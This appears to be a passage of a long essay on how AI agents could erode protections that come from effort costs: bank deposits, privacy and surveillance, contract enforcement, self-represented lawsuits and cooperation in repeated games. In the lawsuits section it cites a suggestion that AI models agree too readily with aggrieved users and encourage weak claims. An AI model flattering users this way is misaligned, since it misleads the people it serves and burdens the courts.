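Slowness also helps when cooperation involves thousands of people who don't know each other, such as a bank's depositors. A bank uses money that its customers can withdraw today to make loans that last for years. This works as long as most customers leave their money in the bank, which is safe for each of them as long as the others do the same.

Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits, on which it pays 1% interest. It keeps $10 million in cash and has lent $90 million for ten years at a fixed 4%. The loans earn $3.6 million a year. Interest on deposits costs $1 million and running the bank costs another $1 million, so the bank makes $1.6 million. Then market interest rates rise by three percentage points, and a rival starts offering savers 4%.

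If depositors with 10% of the money move it within a year, the bank must replace $10 million at the new rate of 4%, and its annual profit falls to $1.3 million. If all the depositors respond, the bank must pay 4% on the whole $100 million and loses $1.4 million a year. It breaks even if about 53% of the money moves.

Selling the loans wouldn't save the bank. New ten-year loans now earn 7%, so a buyer would pay only about $71 million for loans that earn 4%. Together with the cash it already holds, the bank would have about $81 million to repay $100 million in deposits. Depositors who work this out have a reason to withdraw before others do, whatever rate the rival pays. In the US, deposit insurance removes that reason for amounts up to $250,000, but insured customers can still leave for a better rate.

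Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way in March 2023. It announced that it had sold bonds at a loss, and its customers tried to withdraw more than $100 billion within two days. Many were start-ups that held far more than deposit insurance covered and took advice from the same small group of investors. They did this without AI agents, so banks with customers like these had already lost the protection of slow communication.

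### How much banks gain from inattention

Most depositors behave very differently from those start-ups. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) used records of 12 million accounts at 89 US banks and credit unions. Each year, only 5 to 15% of accounts were new. Among closed accounts with a recorded reason, 17% were closed because the customer found a better rate, service or fee elsewhere. More were closed because the customer had moved or died, and the most common reason was that nobody was using the account.

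Egan and colleagues combined these records with data on deposits and interest rates from 2002 to 2023 to estimate a model in which depositors are either awake or asleep. Awake depositors choose the best bank available, while sleeping depositors stay with their current bank. They estimate that about 94% of depositors sleep through any given year. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates reduces the share asleep by only 0.4 percentage points.

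The researchers then made every depositor in the model attentive, leaving the banks' costs and service quality unchanged. The average bank's deposit business lost 58% of its value. Two of the largest US banks would have had a more than 20% probability of default after the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023. With inattentive depositors, the researchers' estimate for JPMorgan Chase never exceeded about 2.5%.

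This suggests that the stability of large banks depends heavily on inattention, but the 20% estimate is probably too high. Egan and colleagues based it partly on the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bank defaults. Those prices include a reward for taking on the risk, so they usually imply more defaults than happen. The calculation also holds the banks' lending fixed, but a bank with alert customers would presumably have made fewer long-term loans.

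The model also contains no bank runs. In the model, a bank defaults when one year's loss exceeds the value of all its future profits, and inattention makes default less likely because savers accept low interest, which raises those future profits at the savers' expense.

A revised version by Egan and colleagues covers more than 900 banks and estimates that inattention accounts for 57% of the deposit business. Its abstract still reports that inattention significantly reduced default probabilities in 2023, but no longer gives the size of the reduction.

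The share of depositors who are inattentive can also be a poor guide to the share of money that stays in the bank. Argyle, Iverson and colleagues found in *The Dynamics of Retail Deposit Balances* that 10% of depositors at 154 US credit unions hold 70% of the money. Depositors with large balances did not respond to interest rates, while those with small balances did. If deposits at the bank in the example were equally concentrated, agents working for the 10% of customers with the largest balances could move $70 million, well above the amount at which the bank starts to lose money.

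### What inattention costs savers

In the model, banks keep 0.68% of deposits a year as a markup when most customers are inattentive and would keep 0.32% if all were attentive. The difference is $36 a year on savings of $10,000. Across the roughly $18 trillion that Americans hold in deposits, it would be about $65 billion a year.

Savers who don't switch accounts lose more when interest rates are high. The average markup was about 0.31% when rates were near zero and 1.27% in 2023, after they had passed 5%. Customers over 65 open new accounts less often than younger people, so they probably lose more than average. An agent that only compared savings rates could help them considerably.

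The low interest also keeps worse banks in business. Egan and colleagues found that banks with poor services or high costs benefit most from inattention, because inattentive customers don't leave for something better. *Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that US banks' deposit businesses were worth about $1.6 trillion in 2022, but would have been worth about $600 billion if all depositors had been paying attention.

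Alert depositors can also give a bank's managers a reason to avoid large risks, if those with uninsured money leave when the bank takes them. Most runs have hit banks that were already in trouble, so preventing those runs might only have postponed the failures and made them more expensive.

However, a depositor who watches interest rates may still ignore risk. Someone with an insured $50,000 has little reason to care whether the bank is sound. An agent told to earn as much interest as possible would move that money to whichever bank pays most, which may be a failing bank that urgently needs cash. If that bank collapses, the insurance fund covers the loss. So agents could weaken the discipline that depositors impose on banks, even while earning savers more interest.

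### Evidence from faster payments

Payments have been getting faster for years, so researchers can measure how people behave when moving money becomes easier. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a study by Xu Lu, Yang Song and Yao Zeng of more than a million US depositors at 1,400 banks and credit unions between 2013 and 2022. When transfers took one day less, depositors moved $239 to $321 more between banks each month, or 20 to 30% of what the median depositor transfers. They also moved more when the bond market was volatile.

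These transfers go in both directions, so a bank whose customers move more money doesn't necessarily end up with less. But its deposits are harder to predict, so it may hold more cash and lend less.

That seems to have happened in Brazil, where a system called Pix has let people make free, instant transfers since 2020. Levy and Ramaswamy, in *Tokenized deposits could affect bank liquidity, maturity transformation*, describe research from 2025 on Pix's first years. When a bank's customers used Pix more, the bank wanted more government bonds and other assets it could sell quickly. It also lent less, and a larger share of its loans went to riskier borrowers.

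Levy and Ramaswamy, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also estimated in August 2026 how much long-term lending US banks could lose. They were mainly interested in tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits in a digital form that customers can transfer instantly at any hour. To measure how well deposits can fund long loans, they use

duration = average life × (1 − β),

where β is the share of a change in market interest rates that the bank passes on to depositors. If deposits stay for five years on average and β is 0.44, their duration is 2.8 years, so they behave like a fixed-rate loan to the bank of about that length. Levy and Ramaswamy estimate that this is roughly the current figure for US banks.

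If the average life of deposits fell by 10%, their duration would also fall by 10%. Banks could then take on about $580 billion less in long-term lending, out of about $7 trillion. Both figures are in ten-year equivalents, the amount of ten-year government bonds that would carry the same interest-rate risk. Levy and Ramaswamy estimate the loss at about $700 billion if deposit rates became 10% more sensitive to market rates, this time assuming an average life of four years.

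These figures show the effect of a hypothetical change, and Levy and Ramaswamy take no view on how likely it is. They mention AI agents only to say that they could theoretically switch deposits without the owner doing anything. They note that banks could maintain their long-term lending by issuing more long-term debt, though this would probably make credit more expensive.

### AI agents as unseen deposit brokers

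US law already has rules for deposits that are moved to get the best rate. A deposit broker places other people's money with banks and tends to move it when a better offer appears. Weak banks have often turned to brokers for cash, which puts the deposit insurance fund at risk. The law therefore lets well-capitalised banks accept brokered deposits freely, but requires banks with adequate capital to get permission from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures deposits. Banks with less capital can't accept them.

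The rules work because banks know when they are dealing with a broker, which usually pools its clients' money in accounts the bank can recognise. An AI agent would probably operate each customer's own account. The bank might notice the customer had connected an outside service, but it wouldn't know that the service had instructions to look for a better rate every morning.

The agent might not count as a broker, because the law exempts agents whose primary purpose is something other than placing deposits. A general assistant that also answers email and books restaurants could easily qualify for this exemption. Even if the agent did count as a broker, bank regulators have power over the banks that accept brokered deposits, not over the brokers.

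A bank could therefore mistake money under an agent's control for ordinary savings. Suppose customers with $60 million of the example bank's deposits now use agents. In the bank's past records, about 10% of deposits left for a better offer each year, so it thinks it can safely use the deposits to fund ten-year loans. When the rival offers 4%, the agents move the $60 million within days. Replacing it at that rate turns the bank's profit of $1.6 million a year into a loss of $0.2 million, although it had made no bad loans.

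Agents could also withdraw money together by mistake. Suppose each agent misreads the news about a sound bank on one day in a thousand and withdraws its owner's money. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about 0.1% of the money leaves each day, which the bank hardly notices. If they all run on one model and misread the same report, there is a 31% chance each year that they all withdraw at once. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, but language models share enough of their errors that a bank shouldn't assume the agents' mistakes are independent.

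Checking less often would help here, as it did with the weekly sales reports. If the agents checked on the bank once a month, the chance of a mistaken mass withdrawal would fall to about 1% a year. They would also take longer to notice real trouble, but that matters less to owners whose deposits are fully insured.

All of this is a forecast. No one appears to have published figures on how much deposit money AI agents move, and the evidence from Pix and US transfers is about people with faster tools. Tokenized deposits could make switching easiest, but Chepkova (2026) reports in *Banks Sell Tokenised Deposits as Fast Money, but the Strategy May Backfire* that the products on offer are mainly for companies and institutions. JPMorgan and Citi both sell them. Customers still have limited ways to move the tokens between banks, although a company owned by large US banks plans a shared network for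 them.

If agents start to move savings on a large scale, banks could pay customers to accept a delay before withdrawing their money. A bank might offer 4% on money that customers can withdraw at once and 4.5% on money that requires three months' notice. An agent that knows its owner's plans could easily decide how much to put in each account. The bank would then know how much money customers could withdraw next week, which it can now only guess from past behaviour. Savers would earn more for leaving their money in place, and people who want long fixed-rate loans would probably pay more.

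## Effort costs that limit lawsuits, surveillance and strict enforcement

People often leave a legal right unused because using it takes too much work. The law lets a curious neighbour read someone's divorce papers at the courthouse, and it lets a shop refuse a return that is one day late. Neighbours and shops seldom do these things, and other people come to rely on that. If AI agents can do the work for almost nothing, people could lose this protection without any change in the law.

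### Protections that no legislature created

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) calls effort costs like these latent structural constraints. A structural constraint is a physical or technological barrier that makes some conduct harder. A fence is an explicit constraint because someone built it to keep people out, whereas a latent constraint is a by-product of the current state of technology.

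One of Surden's examples is paper court files, which are open to the public and can contain social security numbers and bank details. When the files existed only on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the right boxes and search through thousands of pages. Few people would go to that trouble to look into a stranger, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. Once courts put searchable files online, the effort of searching no longer protected people's privacy.

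Surden compares technology that makes searching easier to the repeal of a privacy law. Legal theorists who follow Wesley Hohfeld define many rights by what other people must not do to the holder. If the effort of searching stopped others as reliably as a law would have, people had something close to a right, and the new technology took it away. Surden calls this a "rights-shift". The comparison is politically useful because it may be easier to persuade a legislature to continue an old protection than to create a new one.

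A law may protect people less well than the effort of searching once did. Suppose searching paper court records took two days of work, worth $400. A new law sets a $10,000 fine for misusing the records, but the authorities catch only one offender in a thousand. The expected fine is then $10, much less than the $400 of work that every offender once had to do.

The effort of searching through boxes of records also stopped people who meant no harm, such as a researcher who wanted to study a thousand evictions. Surden therefore suggests that lawmakers identify the conduct they object to and restrict only that. To find threatened protections early, they can ask which tasks a new technology makes easier and what the difficulty of those tasks used to prevent. AI agents reduce the effort of reading, comparing and writing, and that effort has protected people in many ways.

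Deciding which of these protections deserve to survive is harder. When lawmakers never banned something, they may have wanted to allow it, or they may never have thought about it because nobody could do it. Surden accepts that we often can't tell which. Few people would say that tax cheats have a right to the protection they get when inspectors can't read every return closely.

In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though such a record mostly lists arrests and convictions that are already public somewhere. The Court saw a vast difference between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary of them, and it recognised a privacy interest in keeping such information in "practical obscurity".

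So the Court gave legal weight to the effort of searching. But the case concerned only what the government must release from its own files. The ruling doesn't prevent anyone from assembling the scattered records. An AI agent could do so from whatever is online, just as it could piece together the record of a bankruptcy that a credit bureau has deleted.

### What it costs to follow a car

The police also leave some powers unused because using them takes too much work. In United States v. Jones (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution. Five of them also thought that tracking someone for so long invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional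 nor statutory, but practical".

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated how much protection the cost of surveillance had provided. They valued an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes five cars with an agent in each, which costs $275 an hour including the cars' running costs. Tracking it by GPS takes two agents an hour to fit the device and an hour to remove it, plus $40 a month for the tracking service.

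| Method | One day | 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $30 | $30 |

Following a suspect with five cars costs the police another $6,600 for each extra day, so they have to keep asking whether the suspect is worth it. Four weeks of GPS tracking costs nothing more after the first day. With $2 million, a police force could follow about ten people for four weeks each by car, or more than 8,000 by GPS. People can more easily accept broad police powers when the police can afford to use them only in serious cases.

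Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new surveillance technique as a violation of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the previous technique. Following someone with five cars costs about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, so the rule would allow beepers, which fits the Supreme Court's decisions in the 1980s to allow them on public roads. Using a beeper costs almost 300 times as much as GPS tracking, so the rule would treat GPS tracking as a violation.

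They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule could also miss a gradual change. If two successive techniques each cut the cost eightfold, both would pass, although together they make surveillance 64 times cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate AI analysis would become ten times cheaper about every eleven months. Courts would therefore do better to compare each technique's cost with a fixed baseline.

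Bankston and Soltani's figures also leave out the cost of studying the information once the police have it, which AI agents reduce. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to review one day of a car's movements. At $50 an hour, reviewing 1,000 cars costs $25,000 a day. If an agent does it for 10 cents a car, it costs $100. A city with cameras that already read number plates could then watch everyone who drives past them without buying new equipment.

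When surveillance no longer takes much effort, courts can limit it with a legal requirement instead. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, partly because such tracking had become cheap and easy. To get a warrant, an officer has to show a judge evidence against the suspect, so the police again have to choose their targets, based on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the budget.

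### Contracts that nobody reads

Businesses also leave many of their rights unused. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Companies often planned large deals carefully, but they seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. Macaulay concluded that such sanctions were often unnecessary and could do harm.

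Sometimes the two companies had never agreed on the terms. A buyer might send an order with 24 paragraphs of small print on the back. The seller would reply on its own form, with ten to 50 paragraphs that favoured the seller. At the buyer's office, a clerk who handled 100 to 500 forms a day checked the goods and the price on the front and filed both forms. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed said the small print on the two forms often differed or conflicted. They went ahead anyway unless a term was really objectionable.

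An AI agent could easily read all 500 forms. If it reported every conflict, the buyer would have to hold up many orders or knowingly accept terms it disliked. Two companies that had traded for years without a dispute might start to argue over terms for strikes or fires that never happen.

But careful reading could also prevent real disputes. A lawyer and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications. Engineers at one car-parts maker had several times ordered expensive machines without specifying what results the machines had to produce. An agent could have caught that omission before the company signed. The two companies' agents could also settle a conflict in the small print in seconds, before either side has anything at stake.

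So a company may gain from having an agent read every clause but lose from having it pursue every claim. It doesn't have to use the agent for both, but reading every clause can produce a list of unclaimed penalties, which are tempting to claim because they look like money the company is giving away.

If an AI agent lists every breach of contract, it may matter a lot who sees the list. Macaulay found that people in different jobs weigh the advantages and disadvantages of using a contract differently, so the result depends on who has the power to decide. A sales manager who hears about a late payment may think of next year's orders, while a lawyer may think of the payment clause. If only the sales manager knows about the late payment, the lawyer can't act on it. If the agent reports every breach to the legal department, the company could become much stricter without anyone choosing a stricter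 policy.

Macaulay warned that the choice of companies might have biased the results. In Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he says that many later studies of manufacturers and suppliers largely support his article. He is judging his own work, but this suggests that the pattern wasn't peculiar to Wisconsin in the 1960s. We can't tell from the interviews how many of these companies were lenient to protect a relationship and how many because enforcement was too much trouble, and only the second kind of leniency depends on a cognitive limit.

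### Strict terms and lenient managers

Firms treat consumers similarly. Johnston (2006), in *The Return of Bargain*, argues that firms write strict standard terms and then let staff make exceptions because they want lasting relationships with customers. The evidence covers hospital bills, credit cards, mortgages, rent-to-own shops and returned goods.

An example may help explain why these firms don't simply write lenient terms. Suppose a clothes shop gets 100 late returns a month, and each one it accepts costs it $25. Eighty come from good customers, who will each bring in another $60 of profit if the shop accepts the return but will shop elsewhere if it refuses. The other 20 come from people who wear clothes once, return them and never bring in any profit.

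If the shop refuses all late returns, it gains nothing. If the manager can tell the two groups apart and accepts only the good customers' returns, the shop gains 80 × ($60 − $25) = $2,800. Suppose the shop promises in writing to accept late returns, and the number of people who return worn clothes rises from 20 to 120. The shop still gains $2,800 from the good customers but loses $3,000 on the others, so it would soon withdraw the promise. Johnston therefore argues that a law requiring firms to be forgiving would leave both the firms and their customers worse off.

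AI agents acting for customers or for the shop could disturb this arrangement. A customer's agent can ask for an exception every time, because asking takes it no effort. If the embarrassment of arguing with a manager used to deter most people who wear clothes and then return them, the shop may now get 120 of their requests even with strict written terms. If its records let it spot 90% of these abusers without refusing any good customers, it still gains $2,500 a month from allowing exceptions. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it will refuse everyone, including good customers.

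The shop's own agent could do as much damage by applying the terms exactly as written. It would refuse all 100 returns and save the shop $2,500 in refunds this month. The shop would then lose the $4,800 of future profit from the good customers over the following year, and might not connect the loss with the refused returns. Whoever wrote the terms expected staff to make exceptions. A firm that hands enforcement to an agent should therefore write down those exceptions first, which may be hard if staff have always decided case by case.

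Human discretion also harms some people. A patient who doesn't know that the hospital will reduce a bill pays all of it, and a manager may be kinder to customers who look or sound familiar. If every patient's AI agent asked for a reduction, reductions would no longer go mainly to people confident enough to ask. But the hospital's agent might then offer them only to patients it predicts will be profitable.

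### More people suing without a lawyer

Courts offer the best evidence of what happens when using a legal right becomes easier. Anyone can bring a US federal civil case without a lawyer, but they have to pay a $405 fee and write a complaint that identifies a legal claim and supports it with facts. Until recently, few people could easily write such a complaint.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026.

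| Period | Self-represented cases a year | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

By early 2026, the detector found AI-generated text in 18% of complaints. The real figure may be higher, because the archive used underrepresents complaints from people without lawyers.

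Almost all of the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. The number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell. Growth was strongest in types of case where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent and securities cases, which need long expert work after the complaint, hardly changed. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

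Each self-represented case also involves more activity. In mid-2025, these cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. The 38% increase per case explains part of that rise, and an increase of about 87% in the number of cases per court would explain the rest.

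Yet the cases ended about as quickly as before, and in similar ways. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. These figures leave out slower cases, so they can't show whether delays are building up among them.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three signs of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share of complaints with high scores among those written without a court form was 13.9 percentage points above the earlier level.

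The high-scoring complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words versus 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The high-scoring complaints won no more often, though too few cases reached final judgment to rule out a modest difference.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. An AI model can supply citations more easily than the specific facts a judge looks for. It may also agree too readily with people who believe they have been wronged, or encourage them to bring weak cases they would once have dropped. The data can't separate these explanations. As far as the records show, the people who filed the high-scoring complaints were also more often suing for the first time, so inexperience could explain some of the gap.

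The higher dismissal rate for high-scoring complaints is consistent with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found. These complaints made up about 18% of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy find the surge hard to explain without AI, though they don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) disputes that the surge is hard to explain otherwise. Filings had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while many households were falling further into debt, and people in debt get sued and can't pay a lawyer. The response also argues that Shah and Levy's data show the self-represented share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when AI can't have been the reason.

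Debt explains this surge poorly, however, because people sued by creditors are defendants, and the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the fee, fell from 42% to 36%. Hardship may still have contributed, since it can lead someone to sue, for instance to stop a foreclosure.

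Georgetown Law has a better argument, which could explain the jump in 2025, the largest, but not the rise in 2024. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public were withdrawing in 2025. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had stopped bringing new cases. People who might have relied on these agencies had more reason to sue for themselves, and their suits would have been consumer and civil rights cases, where Shah and Levy found much of the growth.

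False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise to 18%. The response also objects that AI detectors can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, but such people filed complaints before 2023 too, and the detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from those years. The sample included cases with lawyers, although the response describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented. The 18% therefore shows that AI text has become common in complaints, but not how many of the additional plaintiffs used it.

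AI probably explains a good part of the increase, since the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints are all consistent with this. Nobody can yet say how large a part, because everyone in the country got the same tools at once, leaving no unaffected courts for comparison.

### What the old barrier kept out

Even if AI caused all of it, the surge wouldn't necessarily be harmful. The effort of suing deterred weak claims, but also good claims for small sums. Suppose writing a complaint takes $2,000 worth of effort, so suing costs $2,405 including the $405 fee. Someone with an 80% chance of winning $2,000 from a dishonest debt collector can expect only $1,600 and won't sue, while someone with a 3% chance of winning $100,000 can expect $3,000 and will.

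If an AI agent cuts the cost of that effort to $50, suing costs $455 in total. The person cheated by the debt collector now sues, and so does someone with a 1% chance of winning $60,000. The court receives a good claim and a bad one, neither of which would have been filed before.

A firm can also profit by cheating customers out of sums too small to sue over. If a company overcharges 10,000 customers by $30 each and complaining takes an afternoon, it will probably keep most of the $300,000. If every customer's AI agent can demand a refund in a minute, overcharging is no longer profitable. In this case the customers' lack of time protected the company at their expense, and removing that limit makes the company more honest.

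Shah and Levy's figures are some evidence that the barrier kept out valid claims. Self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 to over 4,000 a quarter, while settlements among them rose from about 390 to over 900. So roughly a quarter of the additional cases settled, compared with a fifth of cases before. If the barrier had mainly kept out hopeless claims, the additional cases should have settled less often than the earlier ones.

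But companies settle some worthless claims because paying is cheaper than fighting them. If answering a complaint costs a company $2,000, it may pay $500 to avoid doing so. A claimant who spent $2,405 would lose money on that settlement, but one who spent $455 would make $45. We can't tell from the settlement figures how often this happens. Levy told MLex that it is also unclear whether people are getting more justice (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

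Cohen-Sasson adds that a person may value being heard even if they lose. If the number of cases grows and the chance of winning stays the same, more people win.

Judges have to read all these cases, however. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last expanded their number substantially in 1990. Current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect judges' speed to limit what AI can do for people with legal problems. They also expect that when both sides of a lawsuit can work faster, both will produce more. When documents became digital, lawyers used the larger volume to burden their opponents, and costs didn't fall. Shah and Levy's data fit this pattern, as docket entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

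A court could restore part of the barrier by charging a higher fee. In the examples above, a $1,000 fee would stop the 1% claim and the $500 settlement trick. Suing the debt collector would still be worthwhile, but only people who had $1,000 could do it. A deposit that the court returned unless the claim was baseless would cost honest people less in the end. But judges would have to decide which claims were baseless, and their time is already the scarcest part of the system.

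### A quota in place of effort

An institution that receives too many submissions could also set a quota. An online archive of scientific papers, for instance, might limit each researcher to two submissions a month if the effort of writing no longer kept the number down.

Such a limit can easily fail to reduce the total. Suppose 95 researchers submit one paper a month each and five submit five each, for a total of 120. A limit of two cuts this to 105. If AI then helps 20 of the 95 write a second paper, the total rises to 125 without anyone breaking the rule. The limit stops a few people from sending dozens of papers, but it still allows many people to send one more each. Co-authors can also get around it by taking turns as the submitter.

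A quota also applies regardless of quality. When a paper took months to write, its author had a reason to ask whether the idea was worth the time. Under a quota of two papers a month, someone may submit whatever is ready, while a researcher with three good papers has to hold one back. A few weeks' delay does little harm to most papers, but a quota on court claims would be much harder to defend, because a tenant might have three valid claims against the same landlord and a deadline for each.

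## Bounded calculation: does cooperation survive players who think further ahead?

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier sign a contract for exactly ten monthly deliveries and don't expect to deal with each other again. As in the earlier table, each earns 3 a month if both do the work properly and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

In the tenth month there is no future trade to protect, so both firms cut corners, whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in the ninth month and know that good work then won't earn them good work in the tenth, so they cut corners in the ninth month too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth month, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leaves each firm with 10 over the whole contract, when each could have earned 30.

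Both firms earn more if neither can reason very far back from the last month. If both work back one step, they cooperate for nine months, defect in the tenth and earn 28 each. If both work back two steps, they earn 26 each, and each further step they both take lowers each firm's earnings by another 2. But a firm that goes one step further than its partner earns 2 more than it would by stopping at the same point, so each has a reason to go further than the other.

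### Too simple to count

The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation can be rational in such a game if the players' strategies can't exceed a certain complexity. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, describes each player as a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next.

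Permanent punishment takes two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates for nine months and defects in the tenth needs ten states, because it can count the months only by being in a different state each month. A machine with eight states must therefore defect by month eight if it ever defects against a cooperative partner. If that partner punishes permanently, the machine earns at most 7 × 3 + 5 + 2 × 1 = 28, less than the 30 it would earn by cooperating to the end, so two firms limited to eight states have no reason to cheat each other.

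The limit can be much looser in long games. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, cooperation remains possible even when both players have more states than there are rounds, as long as one player's number of states doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the game. For instance, the players could agree on a plan so complicated that following it uses up the states a player would need to count the rounds and cheat.

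In a real firm, the simple machine might be a purchasing clerk who pays promptly if the last delivery was on time and complains if it wasn't. The clerk can find out when the contract ends, but this routine doesn't use the date. An AI agent with the contract in its context window can consider the end date before every payment. This doesn't require an especially capable agent, so this protection could disappear early.

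### A small doubt about the other side

Cooperation can also survive between players who calculate perfectly, if one is even slightly unsure about the other's options, motives or behaviour. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982).

Suppose the supplier expects the manufacturer to defect every month, but thinks there is a chance p that it follows a simple rule and cooperates until someone betrays it. If the supplier defects every month, it earns 14 against the rule-follower and 10 against the constant defector. If it cooperates until the tenth month, or until the manufacturer defects, it earns 32 against the rule-follower and 9 against the constant defector. Cooperating is better when

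32p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p), or p > 1/19.

So a chance just over 5% is enough. In a 100-month contract, 0.5% would be enough, because the supplier still risks only one bad month and has far more to gain.

A manufacturer that calculates perfectly can work this out too, so it will act like a rule-follower for most of the contract to keep the supplier cooperating. The two firms can trade honestly for months even if neither is a rule-follower, as long as neither can be sure that the other isn't one.

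AI agents might remove this doubt. If agents could inspect each other's code, as ARIA hopes, two perfect calculators would recognise each other and defect from the first month. But a firm could also install an agent that follows the simple rule, and prove that it does. Its partner would cooperate for nine months and defect in the tenth, leaving the firm with 27, compared with the 10 it would get with an agent known to be a perfect calculator.

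### People learn to defect, but slowly

People seldom defect from the first round or keep cooperating until the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the choices of 340 people in five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In every experiment, people played the whole repeated game several times with different partners.

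With practice, people settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. They cooperated as long as their partner did, up to a certain round, and defected from then on. Once they did this, the first defection came earlier as they played more games. So cooperation does unravel from the end, but over many games rather than through one player's reasoning before the first move.

Embrey and colleagues explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so at first, learning a threshold strategy removes many early defections. In the earlier experiments, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that where the payoffs favour cooperation, some of it would survive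 even long experience, though it would keep slowly declining.

People also cooperate more in longer games. Embrey and colleagues found that this is better explained by the greater value of cooperation in longer games than by the difficulty of reasoning back through more rounds. Adding rounds raises the value of cooperating, while the risk of trusting the wrong partner stays the same. They measure this tradeoff by how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate conditionally before it is worth doing the same. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the required confidence is 20% in a four-round game and about 6% in a ten-round game. In their new experiment, they varied the number of rounds while keeping the value of cooperation constant, and first-round cooperation hardly differed.

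This counts against the idea that people cooperate in such games mainly because the calculation is too long for them. But the unravelling of cooperation suggests that they learn by trial what they didn't work out in advance. A firm that signs one ten-month contract a year would need decades to get that much practice, while a company whose AI agents handle thousands of contracts could get it within months and pass on what they learned to every copy of the agent.

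### How language models play when the end is known

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end and the same payoffs as in the earlier table. The end-of-game results below pool this game with others that test cooperation.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and about 57% of the time in the last, when cooperating could only lower their payoff. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time at the start and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

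Gemini 3 Pro may have calculated perfectly well, even though its record looks like one step of backward induction rather than all ten. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32, more than any other way of playing. Affonso tested the most capable models only once in each combination, and only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, so the results don't show how two such agents would play against each other, when each could expect the other to defect in round ten.

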